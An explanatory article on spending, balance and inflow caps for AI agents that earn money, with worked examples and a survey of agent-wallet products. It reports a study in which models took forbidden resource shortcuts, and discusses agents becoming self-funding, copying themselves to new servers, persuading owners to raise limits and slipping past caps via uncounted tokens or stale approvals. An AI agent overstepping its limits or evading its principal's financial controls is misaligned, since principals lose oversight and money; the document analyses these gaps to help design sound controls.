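# Caps on spending, holdings and income for AI agents that earn money

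## What a limit on an AI agent's money can and cannot bound

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a large language model connected to tools, that plans and carries out tasks with little human direction. Some agents pay for computing time and data, trade assets, or sell services. A cap on an agent's money is a ceiling on how much the agent may pay out, hold or receive. People who deploy such agents use caps to limit the loss from a mistake, a fraud or a bad plan, much as an employer sets a limit on a company card. The comparison doesn't hold for an agent that earns money, because it can obey a spending limit every day and still have more money each month than the month before.

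The principal is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that sets its limits. The payment provider is the bank, card issuer, wallet company or network that carries out the agent's payments. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, leaves legal responsibility with the principal even when the software picks the seller and starts the payment. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, uses "autonomous financial agent" only for software that keeps assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions itself without human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges. Its term "digital wallet" covers blockchain wallets, stored-value accounts and delegated payment credentials, so an agent can have one without using a blockchain.

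None of that requires the agent to earn anything. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes an agent that does earn money, by selling services, and automatically spends part of the revenue on rented computing and on hiring other agents. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), such an agent breaks even if its expected revenue over some period at least covers its model calls, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. A principal can stop an agent that earns less than this by no longer funding it. Once the agent earns enough to cover these costs, withholding money won't stop it, though the principal can still shut down the machine it runs on.

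How close agents are to that line is changing quickly. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues saw little evidence that agents could support themselves over long periods, but noted that running costs were falling fast, to about a dollar an hour for one system in some configurations. An agent that can finish a job may still not profit from it, because it also has to find the client and pay for its own computing. But one narrow kind of work that pays, or profitable spells with idle time between them, would be enough for an agent to cross the line.

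### Why a growing balance worries people

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, worry about a growing balance because money is useful for almost any goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It needs computing power to run its search and would play better with money for chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of acquiring both, even by breaking into computers and robbing banks unless something in its goals counts against that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's more general version, called the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Money is about the clearest example. Qu and colleagues point out that once a software agent's savings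 exceed the cost of a new server, it can also pay for a running copy of itself, which can earn money too.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to Bostrom's reasoning that because money would help with many goals, an agent will pursue it no matter what else it must sacrifice. Agents have several goals at once. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the instrumental convergence thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because without knowing an agent's goals we often can't tell which of its options would bring more power. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and an agent with a few thousand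 dollars in a wallet is far from that position.

The case for a cap does not rest entirely on this dispute, because an agent can accumulate money without having a drive for it. If a principal tells an agent to run a profitable shop, its balance grows as it follows that instruction. If the agent is later hijacked, misreads an order or pursues a bad goal, it will have more money to do harm with.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides some evidence on what current models do when a rule about resources stands in their way. The experimenters gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an approved procedure and a useful shortcut that most versions of the task forbade. In one task, a team's cloud budget was running short and the model could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The models took the shortcut in 86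 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those. Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling a model that the task was critical had no comparable effect. A limit so tight that an agent cannot finish its work puts it in much the same position as a model whose approved procedure is blocked. However, none of the seven tasks gave a model earnings of its own, so how models would treat a limit on income is a guess.

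### The accounting identity

An agent's net worth is the value of what it owns minus what it owes, which is also how the UN Statistics Division uses the term. Over any stretch of time, and whatever the agent does, the following holds:

> final net worth = starting net worth + inflows − outlays + changes in the value of holdings

Inflows and outlays are payments of money, which an agent may hold as a bank balance or as stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. Holdings are everything else the agent owns, less its debts. If the agent pays $400 for a computer part, outlays and holdings each rise by $400 and net worth doesn't change. If it borrows $400, the new debt cancels the inflow, so net worth again stays the same. Net worth changes when the agent sells its work, when it buys something it uses up, such as an hour of server time, and when the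 price of something it owns changes.

National accountants divide the same total differently. The European Commission's *Balance Sheets* starts with an asset's opening value, adds purchases, subtracts sales and wear, and then adds changes in price and changes in quantity that no transaction explains to reach the closing value. For net worth as a whole, a course on national accounts by van de Ven (2022) uses three terms: saving together with capital transfers, gains and losses on holdings, and those other changes in quantity. Swaps of one asset for another drop out of his version. The identity above includes them because caps mostly act on payments, and a swap involves a payment.

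Without holdings, the identity reduces to one for cash, in which final cash equals starting cash plus inflows minus outlays. *ClawCoin* (2026), which proposes a currency for AI agents, models an agent's treasury this way, as last period's balance plus revenue minus operating cost. This is enough for an agent that buys computing and sells answers, but it leaves out holdings, which may matter most for an agent that trades.

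### Four caps, term by term

A gross outlay cap limits how much the agent pays out, without subtracting what it earns. It can apply to each payment, to each day or month, or to the agent's whole life. A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total by itself, because the agent can make any number of payments. Designers of agent wallets have mostly focused on outgoing money. *The Agent Economy* lists daily limits among its spending policies, and the stablecoin company Circle offers agent wallets with limits on outgoing payments. Gong wants spending caps, approved-seller lists and time limits built in as close to the wallet as possible, where they still hold if the software directing the agent misbehaves. Gong's list includes no cap on what the agent receives or accumulates.

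A cap on net outlay, meaning payments out minus payments in, differs in kind from a cap on spending alone because it sets a floor on the agent's cash. Final cash equals starting cash minus net outlay, so if net outlay can never exceed some amount N, cash can never fall below starting cash minus N. The cap puts no upper limit on the agent's cash, which can rise indefinitely without breaching it.

A prepaid balance also lets an agent spend more as it earns more. This is easy to overlook because a prepaid balance looks like the strictest limit of all. An agent with $1,000 in a wallet and no overdraft can spend $1,000 plus whatever comes in. The wallet is equivalent to a lifetime gross outlay cap of $1,000 only until money comes in.

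A net-position cap applies to the left-hand side of the identity. It is a ceiling on what the agent holds at any moment, counted as assets minus debts. The simplest form, a balance cap, counts only the money in one account. Either form needs a rule for what happens at the ceiling. The provider can refuse further deposits, or it can run a sweep, an automatic transfer of everything above a set balance to an account the agent does not control. (Ampersend, which makes payment software for agents, and Visa each have a way of moving an agent's earnings to its owner.)

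The words "everything" and "does not control" both matter in that definition. Qu and colleagues describe a looser arrangement in which the agent itself, once its private wallet passes a threshold, sends a fraction of the surplus to a wallet it shares with its developer. This bounds the private wallet only if the fraction is large enough. If an agent can reinvest its whole balance at 20% a month, the balance keeps growing when the agent transfers less than a sixth of the surplus each month, whereas it settles somewhere above the threshold when the agent transfers more than a sixth. A principal who does not know the agent's rate of return cannot tell whether a given fraction is large enough, but sweeping the whole surplus bounds the balance at any rate of return.

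Finally, an inflow cap limits the total the agent receives in a period, regardless of what it spends. If the agent may receive at most F per period, then after T periods its cash is at most its starting cash plus F × T. It reaches that maximum only if it receives the full F every period and spends nothing. Cash can still grow under the cap, but at most linearly, whereas reinvested profits would otherwise compound.

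### Twelve months, starting from $1,000

Suppose an agent starts with $1,000 and has a business where each dollar spent during a month returns $1.20 at the end of that month. It reinvests as much as its cap allows. The last column of the table adds a side income of $300 a month, which is discussed later.

| Cap | Paid out over the year | Cash after 12 months | Cash after 12 months with $300 a month of extra income |
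|---|---|---|---|
| None | $39,581 | $8,916 | $20,790 |
| Net outlay, $1,000 in total | $39,581 | $8,916 | $20,790 |
| Gross outlay, $1,000 a month | $12,000 | $3,400 | $7,000 |
| Balance, $2,000 with a monthly sweep | $21,368 | $2,000, with $3,274 swept | $2,000, with $7,100 swept |
| Inflow, $1,200 a month | $12,000 | $3,400 | $6,400 |

With no cap, the balance grows by a factor of 1.2 each month for twelve months and reaches $8,916. The net outlay cap doesn't change this result. Each month the agent spends its entire balance, so its running total of payments out minus payments in rises to exactly $1,000, then falls again when the month's receipts arrive. Over the year the agent pays out $39,581 from a wallet that its principal loaded once with $1,000. A stricter net outlay cap slows growth without stopping it. With a limit of $200, the agent has to keep $800 in reserve and can invest only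 $200 at first, but every profit raises the amount it may spend next, and after a year it has $2,583.

The gross outlay cap stops the agent from increasing its monthly stake. If it starts with $1,000 and can invest only $1,000 a month at a 20% return, it makes $200 a month and has $3,400 after twelve months. It would finish with the same amount under a lifetime cap of $12,000. It could invest faster at first, but it would run out of allowance in the seventh month, and its profit would still be 20% of what it had paid out. Neither cap limits the rate of return. If the agent finds a business that returns $2 for each dollar, it can reach $13,000 under the monthly cap.

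Under the $2,000 balance cap, the agent grows unhindered for three months. At the end of the fourth it would hold $2,073.60, and the sweep takes the $73.60. In each of the eight remaining months it turns $2,000 into $2,400 and loses $400 to the sweep. It finishes with $2,000, while the owner has collected about $3,274. Counting both amounts, the owner is about $3,640 worse off than with no cap, but nearly $1,900 better off than under the gross outlay cap. This arrangement will suit a principal who is concerned only with how much money the agent controls. It is less suited to limiting how much the agent does in the world, since the agent paid out $21,368 in the year (the table's second column), well above what the gross outlay cap permitted.

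The agent also ends with $3,400 under the inflow cap, but only because a $1,000 outlay happens to bring in exactly the permitted $1,200. The guaranteed bound, starting cash plus F × T, is $15,400. An agent with no cap would have less than that after a year, so the guarantee by itself is of little use over twelve months. The uncapped agent's compounding balance passes the bound only in the seventeenth month. If margins improve, the agent ends with more under the inflow cap too, though the increase is smaller than under the gross outlay cap. At $2 back per dollar, it would spend $600 to receive its permitted $1,200, gain $600 a month and finish with $8,200, compared with $13,000 under the gross outlay cap.

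### Income without spending, and gains without income

Suppose the same agent also sells $300 a month of services that cost it nothing to provide, for example by answering questions with computing time that its principal has already paid for. No outlay cap limits this income. Even a gross outlay cap of zero, which would close the reinvestment business, leaves an agent that started with $1,000 holding $4,600 after a year. Under the $1,000 monthly cap, the extra income raises the total from $3,400 to $7,000.

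The $300 counts towards the $1,200 inflow cap, but an agent trying to grow will respond by dropping its least profitable work. It can take the free $300, spend only $750 to bring in the other $900, and gain $450 a month where it used to gain $200. That gets it to $6,400 without ever receiving more than before. The cap limits turnover, but an agent can make its turnover more profitable. Only the balance cap gives the same result as in the simpler case. The agent still ends with $2,000, and the sweep removes $7,100.

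The balance cap fails in the next variant, where the agent spends its first $1,000 on an asset, such as a little-known digital token, that then triples in price. Payments out total $1,000, which satisfies both the gross and the net outlay cap, and payments in are zero. The account balance is also zero, so there is nothing to sweep, yet the agent is worth $3,000. This appears only in the last term of the identity, and of the four caps, only a net-position cap covers that term.

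Even then, the cap has to use the right price. If the principal's books value the tokens at the $1,000 they cost, they show no breach of a $2,000 cap. Marked to market, meaning valued at the current market price, the tokens are worth $3,000, which is $1,000 over the cap. Somebody must then sell or remove a third of them to bring the agent back within the cap.

An inflow cap would apply once the agent sold its tokens for cash. At $1,200 a month, selling all $3,000 of them would take three months. But the agent might never sell them, because it could trade them directly for another asset or pay a supplier with them.

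A cap stated in dollars does not fix how much computing an agent can buy, because the price of computing changes. *ClawCoin* distinguishes an agent's balance from its execution capacity, the amount of computing that the balance can pay for. If the price halves, an agent that never holds more than $2,000 can run twice as many copies of itself. A principal who set the cap to limit computing would have to lower it as prices fell.

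### What someone has to observe

Each cap is only as good as somebody's view of the terms it constrains. In principle the requirements are these:

- For a gross outlay cap, every payment out during the period. Income and assets are irrelevant.
- For a net outlay cap, payments out and payments in, or just the cash balance and the starting figure, since the difference between those two gives the same number.
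- For a balance cap, the balance of one account.
- For a full net-position cap, every asset and every debt in every account, with a current price for each.
- For an inflow cap, every receipt in every account, with its source and, where the agent receives something other than money, its value.

A cap on an agent's total spending has to cover every account the agent uses, but a payment provider sees only the accounts it runs. If three providers each correctly enforce a $1,000 monthly cap on outlays, the agent can still spend $3,000 a month. When an agent moves $500 between its own wallets at two providers, one provider records an outlay and the other an inflow, though the agent is no richer or poorer. An inflow cap therefore requires knowing the source of each receipt, as does telling sales apart from loans, refunds and top-ups from the principal, which all look the same in a list of deposits.

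Gong proposes that each agent payment carry a file of evidence containing the principal's mandate, the budget, the seller's identity, the quoted price, the transaction and proof of delivery. With complete files, an auditor could check a spending cap to the cent, but the files would not show what a token is worth months after the agent bought it.

Limits also differ in when someone can enforce them. An outgoing payment needs the provider's cooperation, so the provider can refuse it before the money moves. Someone else initiates a deposit, but it still passes through the provider, which can return it or transfer it elsewhere. When something the agent already owns rises in price, there is no payment to refuse. To enforce a ceiling in that case, someone must check the price repeatedly and have the power to take assets from the agent when the price puts it over the ceiling.

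## Circle's agent wallets: limits on outgoing payments

Circle issues the dollar stablecoin USDC and the euro stablecoin EURC, and provides wallets that an AI agent operates through typed commands. Circle suggests using the wallets to pay for online services, run trading strategies and exchange services with other agents, so at least some of these agents will have income. All the limits an owner can place on a wallet apply to outgoing payments. They are a clear example of a gross outlay cap, and Circle documents them in enough detail to show what such a cap counts and misses.

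An owner who wants custom limits must set four together, for a single payment, a day, a week and a month, and each must be at least as large as the one before. An example in Circle's instructions uses $100, $500, $2,000 and $5,000. The periods are rolling, not calendar-based, so a payment stops counting towards the daily limit 24 hours after the agent makes it. If a thief hijacks an agent with these limits and makes it pay out as fast as it can, the owner loses $500 on the first day, and the agent reaches the weekly limit on the fourth day and the monthly limit on the sixteenth. The smaller limits don't change how much the owner can lose in a month, but they give the owner about two weeks to notice the theft before the full amount is gone.

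If the owner sets no limit, Circle caps a wallet's outgoing payments at 100 USDC a month. Limits apply to each wallet separately, and Circle allows each user five wallets, so an agent that receives income in all five could pay out 500 USDC a month under the default.

To change a limit, someone has to enter a one-time code that Circle sends by email. The code is meant to stop an agent from raising its own limit. In May 2026, Circle's instructions had the agent start the command, ask the human for the six-digit code and enter it, so the human had to trust that the agent had set the limits it described. Under newer instructions, in skills.sh's *agent-wallet-policy* (2026), the human runs the command in their own terminal. Even then, the code won't stop an agent that can read the owner's email.

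The wallet's signing key exists in two shares. A payment needs both, and the agent has access to neither, so it can only send Circle a request. If the request would break a limit, Circle rejects it before anything reaches the blockchain, which matters because nobody can reverse a blockchain transfer.

The limits cover only payments that go through Circle. The same command-line program can import a wallet whose key is stored on the user's own machine, and Circle warns that its spending policies don't apply to such a wallet. An agent that sells services could give its customers the address of one of these wallets, and Circle's limits wouldn't restrict what it did with the income.

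### How Circle counts a trade

On Ethereum and similar blockchains, swapping one token for another often takes two steps. The wallet first approves a contract (a program on the blockchain) to withdraw up to a stated amount of a token. The contract then withdraws the tokens and sends back the other token. Circle counts the full approved amount toward the agent's limit when the agent submits the approval, and doesn't count the withdrawal. An agent that approves $1,000 and swaps $100 has used $1,000 of its limit, so Circle recommends approving only the amount needed.

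If an agent with a $1,000 monthly limit swaps $100 of USDC into ether, Ethereum's own currency, and then back into USDC, Circle adds $100 to the running total for the first swap. The second swap adds nothing because it spends ether, and the limit applies only to USDC and EURC. Circle also doesn't subtract the USDC that comes back. After ten round trips, the agent has used up its monthly limit but still has its $100, apart from fees and price changes. Under the default limit, it would have to stop after one round trip. Receiving $5,000 from customers would not affect the total.

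MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, which governs a rival agent wallet, is stricter about trades. MetaMask estimates the dollar value of every token that leaves the wallet, so an agent that swaps 10 USDC into ether and later swaps the ether into DAI, another dollar stablecoin, has used $20 of its daily limit. Under a net outlay cap, the two swaps would count as roughly zero. If a transaction would exceed the limit, MetaMask asks for the owner's approval rather than refusing the transaction.

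A cap on gross spending is awkward for an agent that trades. An owner who wants the agent to buy $100 of tokens twenty times a month needs a monthly Circle limit of at least $2,000, and that limit would also let the agent give away $2,000 if it had that much. The owner probably cares about losses but has to set the cap according to turnover.

Circle's limits also miss some outgoing payments, because they don't count ether or many other tokens the wallet can hold. An agent that earns ether, or buys $100 of it every month and keeps it, could later send it all away without using any of its limit. Circle recommends combining the limit with a list of permitted contracts, which leaves fewer ways to do this.

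Unused approvals are another gap, because a contract can draw on an old approval without going through Circle's checks. If, in each of three months, an agent approves a different contract to withdraw $1,000, all three contracts could withdraw in the fourth month, taking $3,000 from the wallet. Circle would have counted those approvals when the agent made them, but it may have missed older ones, because an October 2026 version of the instructions described the limits as covering only USDC transfers. The skills.sh instructions still require agents to describe the coverage of approvals as unverified unless someone has confirmed that the new counting is in effect.

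### Session budgets, policy rules and cards

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched its own agent wallets in February 2026, for agents that spend, earn and trade. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes limits on each transaction and on an agent's spending in a session. Coinbase also supplies a skill for selling services to other agents, but describes no limit on the proceeds. Developers can write more detailed rules with Coinbase's *Policy Engine*, which accepts or rejects a transaction according to its value, recipient, network or contents. One available test, netUSDChange, adds up the dollar value of the assets that a transaction transfers or exposes to withdrawal. Although the name suggests a net figure, Coinbase's description doesn't mention subtracting what comes in. The test also applies to one transaction at a time, so it keeps no monthly total.

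AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lets agents pay from wallets at Coinbase or at Privy, which the payments company Stripe owns. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* (2026) says that every payment belongs to a session with a maximum spend and an expiry time, and that AWS checks the remaining budget before it signs. The example in *Create a payment session* is $100 for 60 minutes. This limits the loss from a single misunderstanding or a payment that the agent keeps repeating, but it doesn't limit monthly spending unless somebody also limits the number of sessions, since thirty sessions of $100 come to $3,000.

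Fireblocks, which safeguards digital assets for companies, says it limits its payment agent's spending through policy rules that it enforces itself, not through the agent's own code. The limits therefore hold even if an attacker takes over the machine the agent runs on. A company can cap each payment and the total per hour or day, restrict the recipients, and require human approval for large payments. Fireblocks describes the balance of an agent's account as "a hard ceiling on what the agent can ever spend" and advises companies to keep that balance small.

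*Agentic wallet contracts*, the documentation for agent wallets on the TON blockchain, describes wallets whose only spending limit is their balance. An agent with an active key has complete control of everything in its wallet, but TON reassures owners that it "can only spend what was deposited". The wallets are still an unaudited preview.

Both descriptions are accurate only while the owner is the sole depositor, because the agent can also spend what its customers pay in. At Fireblocks, the hourly or daily cap still applies to the larger balance. TON has no intermediary that could refuse a payment, but the owner can withdraw the money or cancel the agent's key at any time.

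Mercury, a financial technology company for businesses, launched payment cards for agents in August 2026. According to Mercury's *Agent cards*, only a person can create a card, change its daily, weekly or monthly limit, or unfreeze it. A company can also restrict the merchants and kinds of purchase, and Mercury automatically declines anything outside those rules, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reported. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes similar cards, with limits per transaction or over a rolling period. These cards draw on the company's money and don't store the agent's earnings. If the agent's customers pay the company, the agent can spend that revenue only up to the card's limit. An agent that can only access money through such a card will struggle to build up savings, unless it buys something it can store, such as prepaid computing credit.

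None of the documentation from Circle, Coinbase, Fireblocks, TON, AWS or Mercury describes a limit on what an agent receives or holds. AWS's *SessionLimits*, which specifies the limits a session can have, contains only one field, for the maximum amount spent. Fireblocks comes closest with its advice to keep balances small, but that advice concerns how much the company puts in. A research design called *AESP* (2026) sets a minimum balance rather than a maximum, and rejects any payment that would leave the agent with less.

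### What the provider has to see

To enforce a spending cap, a provider needs the amount of the payment and a running total of earlier ones, plus the payee if the owner has restricted who the agent can pay. It has all of this at the moment of payment, because the agent must state an amount and a payee, and the provider handled the earlier payments itself. The provider adds the new payment to the total and compares the result with the cap. It doesn't have to know what the agent bought or whether the price was fair. Gong expects such judgements, including whether a seller suits the agent's task, to happen mostly off the blockchain because they take interpretation.

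If an agent has $100 left and sends two requests for $60 at once, together they exceed the budget even though each fits within it. *AESP* deals with this by counting money set aside for payments still in progress. The final price may also be unknown when the agent authorises a payment. Many of these agents pay through x402, a protocol that lets a website charge software for each request. In one version, the agent authorises a maximum and the seller later charges for actual use, so the provider must either count the maximum or wait for the final price. When an agent pays in a token whose price moves, the provider also needs a dollar value. MetaMask gets one by simulating the transaction before signing, but admits that it can't simulate every transaction and doesn't yet count certain signed permissions to withdraw tokens.

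Measuring income is much harder. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* reports on a study in which Shengchen Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments made on the Base blockchain over 280 days. The payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents. The researchers classed 21% of them as fictitious and another 64% as transfers within groups of wallets that their analysis linked. They could trace only $187,861 to services advertised in a public catalogue, but this is a minimum because they couldn't see services outside the catalogue. The classifications don't prove that anyone meant to deceive.

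None of this affects a spending cap, which limits what leaves the wallet regardless of who receives it. But if a provider tried to cap an agent's earnings by adding up deposits, the total would, in data like these, have little to do with sales.

Cost probably isn't the only reason spending caps are so common. An owner has an obvious reason to want protection from a runaway bill, and much less reason to ask for a limit on what an agent earns for them. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a case from late 2025 in which two agents ran up a $47,000 bill by asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed.

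### A formal budget on consumption

Ye and Tan propose that every task come with a contract that sets a budget for each resource the agent may consume. These include tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), web searches and outside costs in dollars. If the agent has used an amount c(t) of some resource by time t, and its budget for that resource is b, the contract requires

> c(t) ≤ b

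for every resource until the contract ends. A monitor outside the agent checks consumption after each action and halts the agent once it breaches any budget. When an agent hands part of its work to others, their combined consumption must also fit within the original budget. Since consumption is cumulative, c(t) can never fall. Applied to dollars, the rule is a gross outlay cap for the life of the task.

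The contract has no term for earnings. Subtracting the agent's revenue so far, r(t), would change the rule to c(t) − r(t) ≤ b, a cap on net outlay. The monitor might never halt a profitable agent under that rule.

A limit on payments is easier to enforce than a token budget. A payment provider that knows the price in advance can refuse a payment before any money moves, but nobody knows how many tokens a call to a language model will use until it has finished. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

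The contracts reduced token use in an experiment by Ye and Tan. They gave a pair of agents 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and the other reviewing it, and ran each problem with and without a contract. Average use fell by 90% under contract, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The agents under contract were also allowed only three rounds of revision instead of six, so the token budget can't explain the whole reduction.

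### Savings behind a spending cap

A defender of spending caps could argue that it doesn't matter that an agent's balance may grow without limit, because money does harm only when someone spends it. An agent with $50,000 in its wallet and a $100 spending limit can do $100 worth of damage, the same as an agent with $100.

If the cap covers every transfer out over the agent's whole life, this largely holds. Once the agent has paid out its allowance, any further income stays in the wallet until a human does something with it. But Circle's treatment of ether and old approvals shows how easily some transfers can escape a cap. A large locked balance also increases the reward for getting the cap lifted. A thief would go to more trouble to obtain the owner's one-time code for $50,000 than for $50, and an agent that wanted a higher limit might likewise try harder to talk its owner into one.

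The argument is weaker for a monthly cap, because the allowance renews each month. If an agent has saved $12,000 and may spend $1,000 a month, it can spend up to the limit for a year without more money from its principal. The cap still limits how fast things can go wrong, but the principal can no longer stop the agent by cutting off its funding. At the running cost of a dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues cite, an agent that never stopped would spend about $730 a month, which is below the cap, and its savings would last 500 days. With a cap of $100 a month, the savings would last ten years, but the agent could afford to run for only 100 hours a month.

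The principal can still freeze the wallet, lower the limit or switch off the machine. Qu and colleagues argue that switching off one machine is no longer enough once the agent can start copies of itself on other machines faster than people take them down. Until then, an attentive principal has lost fairly little.

A principal who isn't paying attention has lost more control. An agent that depends on its owner's money stops if the owner forgets about it, goes bankrupt or dies. But one with savings and a monthly allowance that renews automatically carries on until the money runs out, unless someone notices a problem and freezes the wallet.

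An expiry time can restore some of this protection. When a payment session at AWS expires, the money stays in the wallet, but the agent can't spend it through AWS until someone opens another session. If nobody did, even an agent with a year's savings would be unable to spend them within the hour. This safeguard depends on a person opening the sessions, but AWS also offers a setting that automatically creates or reuses one, with a default budget, when a developer's program calls the agent.

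## Ampersend and Visa: moving an agent's earnings to its owner

When an agent has a spending limit, its owner can keep savings from building up by withdrawing them, but doing this by hand depends on the owner remembering. Ampersend's software for agents has a feature called Auto-Collect that withdraws the money automatically. Ampersend's *Configuration* describes three settings. The trigger threshold is the balance at which a transfer starts, and the reserve is the minimum that must stay in the wallet. The collection address is where the money goes, which is the owner's main account unless the owner enters another address.

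Having a trigger above the reserve saves transfers. If both were $60, almost every sale would set off a transfer of its own.

Ampersend also offers the reverse, auto top-up, which refills the wallet from the main account up to the agent's daily spending limit. An owner who uses both features must set the reserve above the daily limit. Ampersend gives no reason, but the rule probably prevents auto top-up from reversing sweeps. With a daily limit of $50 and a reserve of $20, a sweep could take the wallet down to $20, and auto top-up would then send back $30.

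### Thirty dollars a day

Suppose an agent has a daily limit of $50, a reserve of $60 and a trigger of $100. It takes in $50 a day from customers and spends $20 on running costs, so it nets $30 a day. Suppose also that the software checks the balance at the end of each day and a sweep takes everything above the reserve.

The agent starts with $60. It has $90 after one day and $120 after two, when Auto-Collect sends $60 to the owner and the cycle starts again. After a year the owner has collected $10,920 and the wallet contains $90. Without Auto-Collect, the wallet would contain $11,010. With no customers and no help from its owner, the agent could cover its running costs for 550 days from that balance, compared with three days from the $60 reserve.

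The balance in this example never exceeds $120, but it could go higher. Just after any check, the wallet holds less than $100, either because it was already below the trigger or because the sweep has just reduced it to $60. The most it can hold is therefore the $100 trigger plus whatever arrives before the next check. If a customer pays $5,000 in the morning, the agent has more than $5,000 until the evening, although its daily limit lets it spend only $50 of that. Ampersend describes its monitoring as continuous, which would shorten the wait to the time a transfer takes.

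Ampersend sells Auto-Collect as a cash management feature that will "reduce idle balances and centralize funds without manual action". It describes only its spending limits as helping to prevent runaway spending and abuse. An owner who uses Auto-Collect as a cap may lose a good deal if a sweep arrives a day late and the agent misbehaves, while a company using it just to manage cash would lose almost nothing from the delay.

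Still, Auto-Collect does reduce how much an attacker can steal by taking over an agent's machine, since a wallet with $100 in it is a much smaller loss than one with $11,000. Ampersend enforces its spending limits in the software library that developers build into their agents, so such an attacker may have a better chance of getting around them than around limits that a provider checks on its own servers.

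The sweep takes the agent's savings but leaves it enough income to cover its running costs. The owner still can't stop the agent by withholding money unless the sweep takes that income too.

### Earnings in the owner's wallet

In Visa CLI, Visa's experimental agent wallet, the money belongs to the owner from the start. The first version, which The Block's *Visa Crypto Labs rolls out command line tool for AI bot payments* covered in March 2026, let agents pay for web services. Pkg Stats' *@visa/cli* reproduces Visa's instructions for a May 2026 version, in which agents spent prepaid credits under daily and per-payment limits. Buying credits with a card required a biometric check on the owner's own computer. Apart from sign-up and referral bonuses of a dollar or two, all the money an agent could spend came from its owner, so the prepaid balance capped its spending until the owner added more.

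The next version lets other people pay the agents. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reported that Cuy Sheffield, head of Visa Crypto Labs, announced it on 22 November. *Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins* (Faisal, 2026) describes agents that make 15-second video ads, compose music or answer paid surveys in return for OUSD, a dollar stablecoin. The owner verifies each agent with a Visa card, but agents spend OUSD from the owner's wallet rather than charging the card. Only the owner can add or withdraw funds. One account can have up to 25 agents, each with its own signing key and spending limits. The agents' pay presumably goes into the same wallet, since Faisal says they can spend their OUSD balance on other online services.

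The amounts are small so far, and only invited US cardholders can take part. According to CoinLab's *Visa launches AI agent wallet paying out in OUSD* (2026), Taskmarket, the first marketplace for these agents, listed just over 25 open tasks on 23 November, paying 10 to 50 OUSD each. But one $25 task a day would pay for an agent that costs a dollar an hour to run.

Whether an agent's earnings raise the amount it may spend depends on how Visa defines the spending limits, which Faisal doesn't explain. Visa CLI runs on a blockchain called Tempo, whose own system of limits fits his description. According to Tempo, one wallet can have several keys with independent spending limits, and Tempo's *TIP-1011* lists budgets for agents as one reason for limits that renew each period. Under the rules in Tempo's *Account Keychain Precompile*, each payment reduces what a key may still spend, a new period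 restores the full amount, and a key with a limit can't change that limit itself. Receiving money from a customer doesn't appear to increase what the key may still spend. If Visa uses these keys, which seems likely, an agent that earns $40 has the same spending limit as before.

Earnings can still increase what an agent can spend under a fixed limit, because it can spend only the smaller of its remaining limit and its wallet balance. If the limit is $50 and the wallet contains $20, the agent can spend $20. If it then earns $40, it can spend $50. Had the wallet already contained $200, the $40 would not have changed the amount it could spend. The effect matters most to an owner who follows Fireblocks's advice to keep the balance small.

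Because the agents share a wallet, one agent's earnings can pay for another's spending. If an owner connects 25 agents, each limited to $50 a day, and deposits only $100, they can spend just $100 between them at first, but once their earnings raise the balance to $1,250, they can spend all of it in a day.

Faisal mentions no limit on the wallet's balance and no automatic withdrawal. On that description, Visa CLI caps each agent's gross spending, and the owner has to remember to withdraw the profits. Preventing an agent from withdrawing money also offers less protection than it seems to, because the agent could buy worthless services from an accomplice. Its spending limit would then bound the loss.

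### How banks move a surplus

Businesses use similar rules for ordinary bank accounts, and the planned digital euro would have a similar rule for individuals. Mercury's *Setting up auto transfer rules* describes a rule that keeps an account below a maximum by moving any excess to another account, which can happen daily, weekly, monthly or on chosen days. Brex's *Automatic transfers* describes a similar rule that runs on scheduled business days, before banks open. If a transfer fails, for instance because the connection to an outside bank has expired, Brex emails the customer but doesn't try again until the next scheduled date.

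These schedules matter more for an agent than for most companies. The table shows the highest balance the agent earning $30 a day would reach if a bank rule capped its account at $100.

| How often the rule runs | Highest balance | Highest balance if one transfer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | $130 | $160 |
| Every 7 days | $310 | $520 |
| Every 30 days | $1,000 | $1,900 |

For this agent, a monthly rule with a $100 maximum is in practice a cap of about $1,000, or more if its business improves.

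Mercury also lets a customer move a percentage of each deposit as it arrives. This removes the delay, but like the partial transfers that Qu and colleagues describe, it caps the balance only if the percentage is large enough. If the rule takes half of the $50 that the agent in the example receives each day, the agent keeps $25, spends $20 of it and saves the other $5. To stop the balance from growing, the rule must take at least 60%, or 80% if the agent's costs fall to $10 a day.

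At 100%, the rule takes every deposit. However much the agent earns, it then depends on its owner for each day's expenses, and the owner can again stop it by withholding money. The owner needs one account for receiving payments and another for the agent's spending, because Mercury counts transfers between a customer's own accounts as incoming funds. If the owner sent $50 for expenses to the receiving account, the rule would take it out again. The company cards for agents at Mercury and Stripe create much the same dependence when customers pay the company directly.

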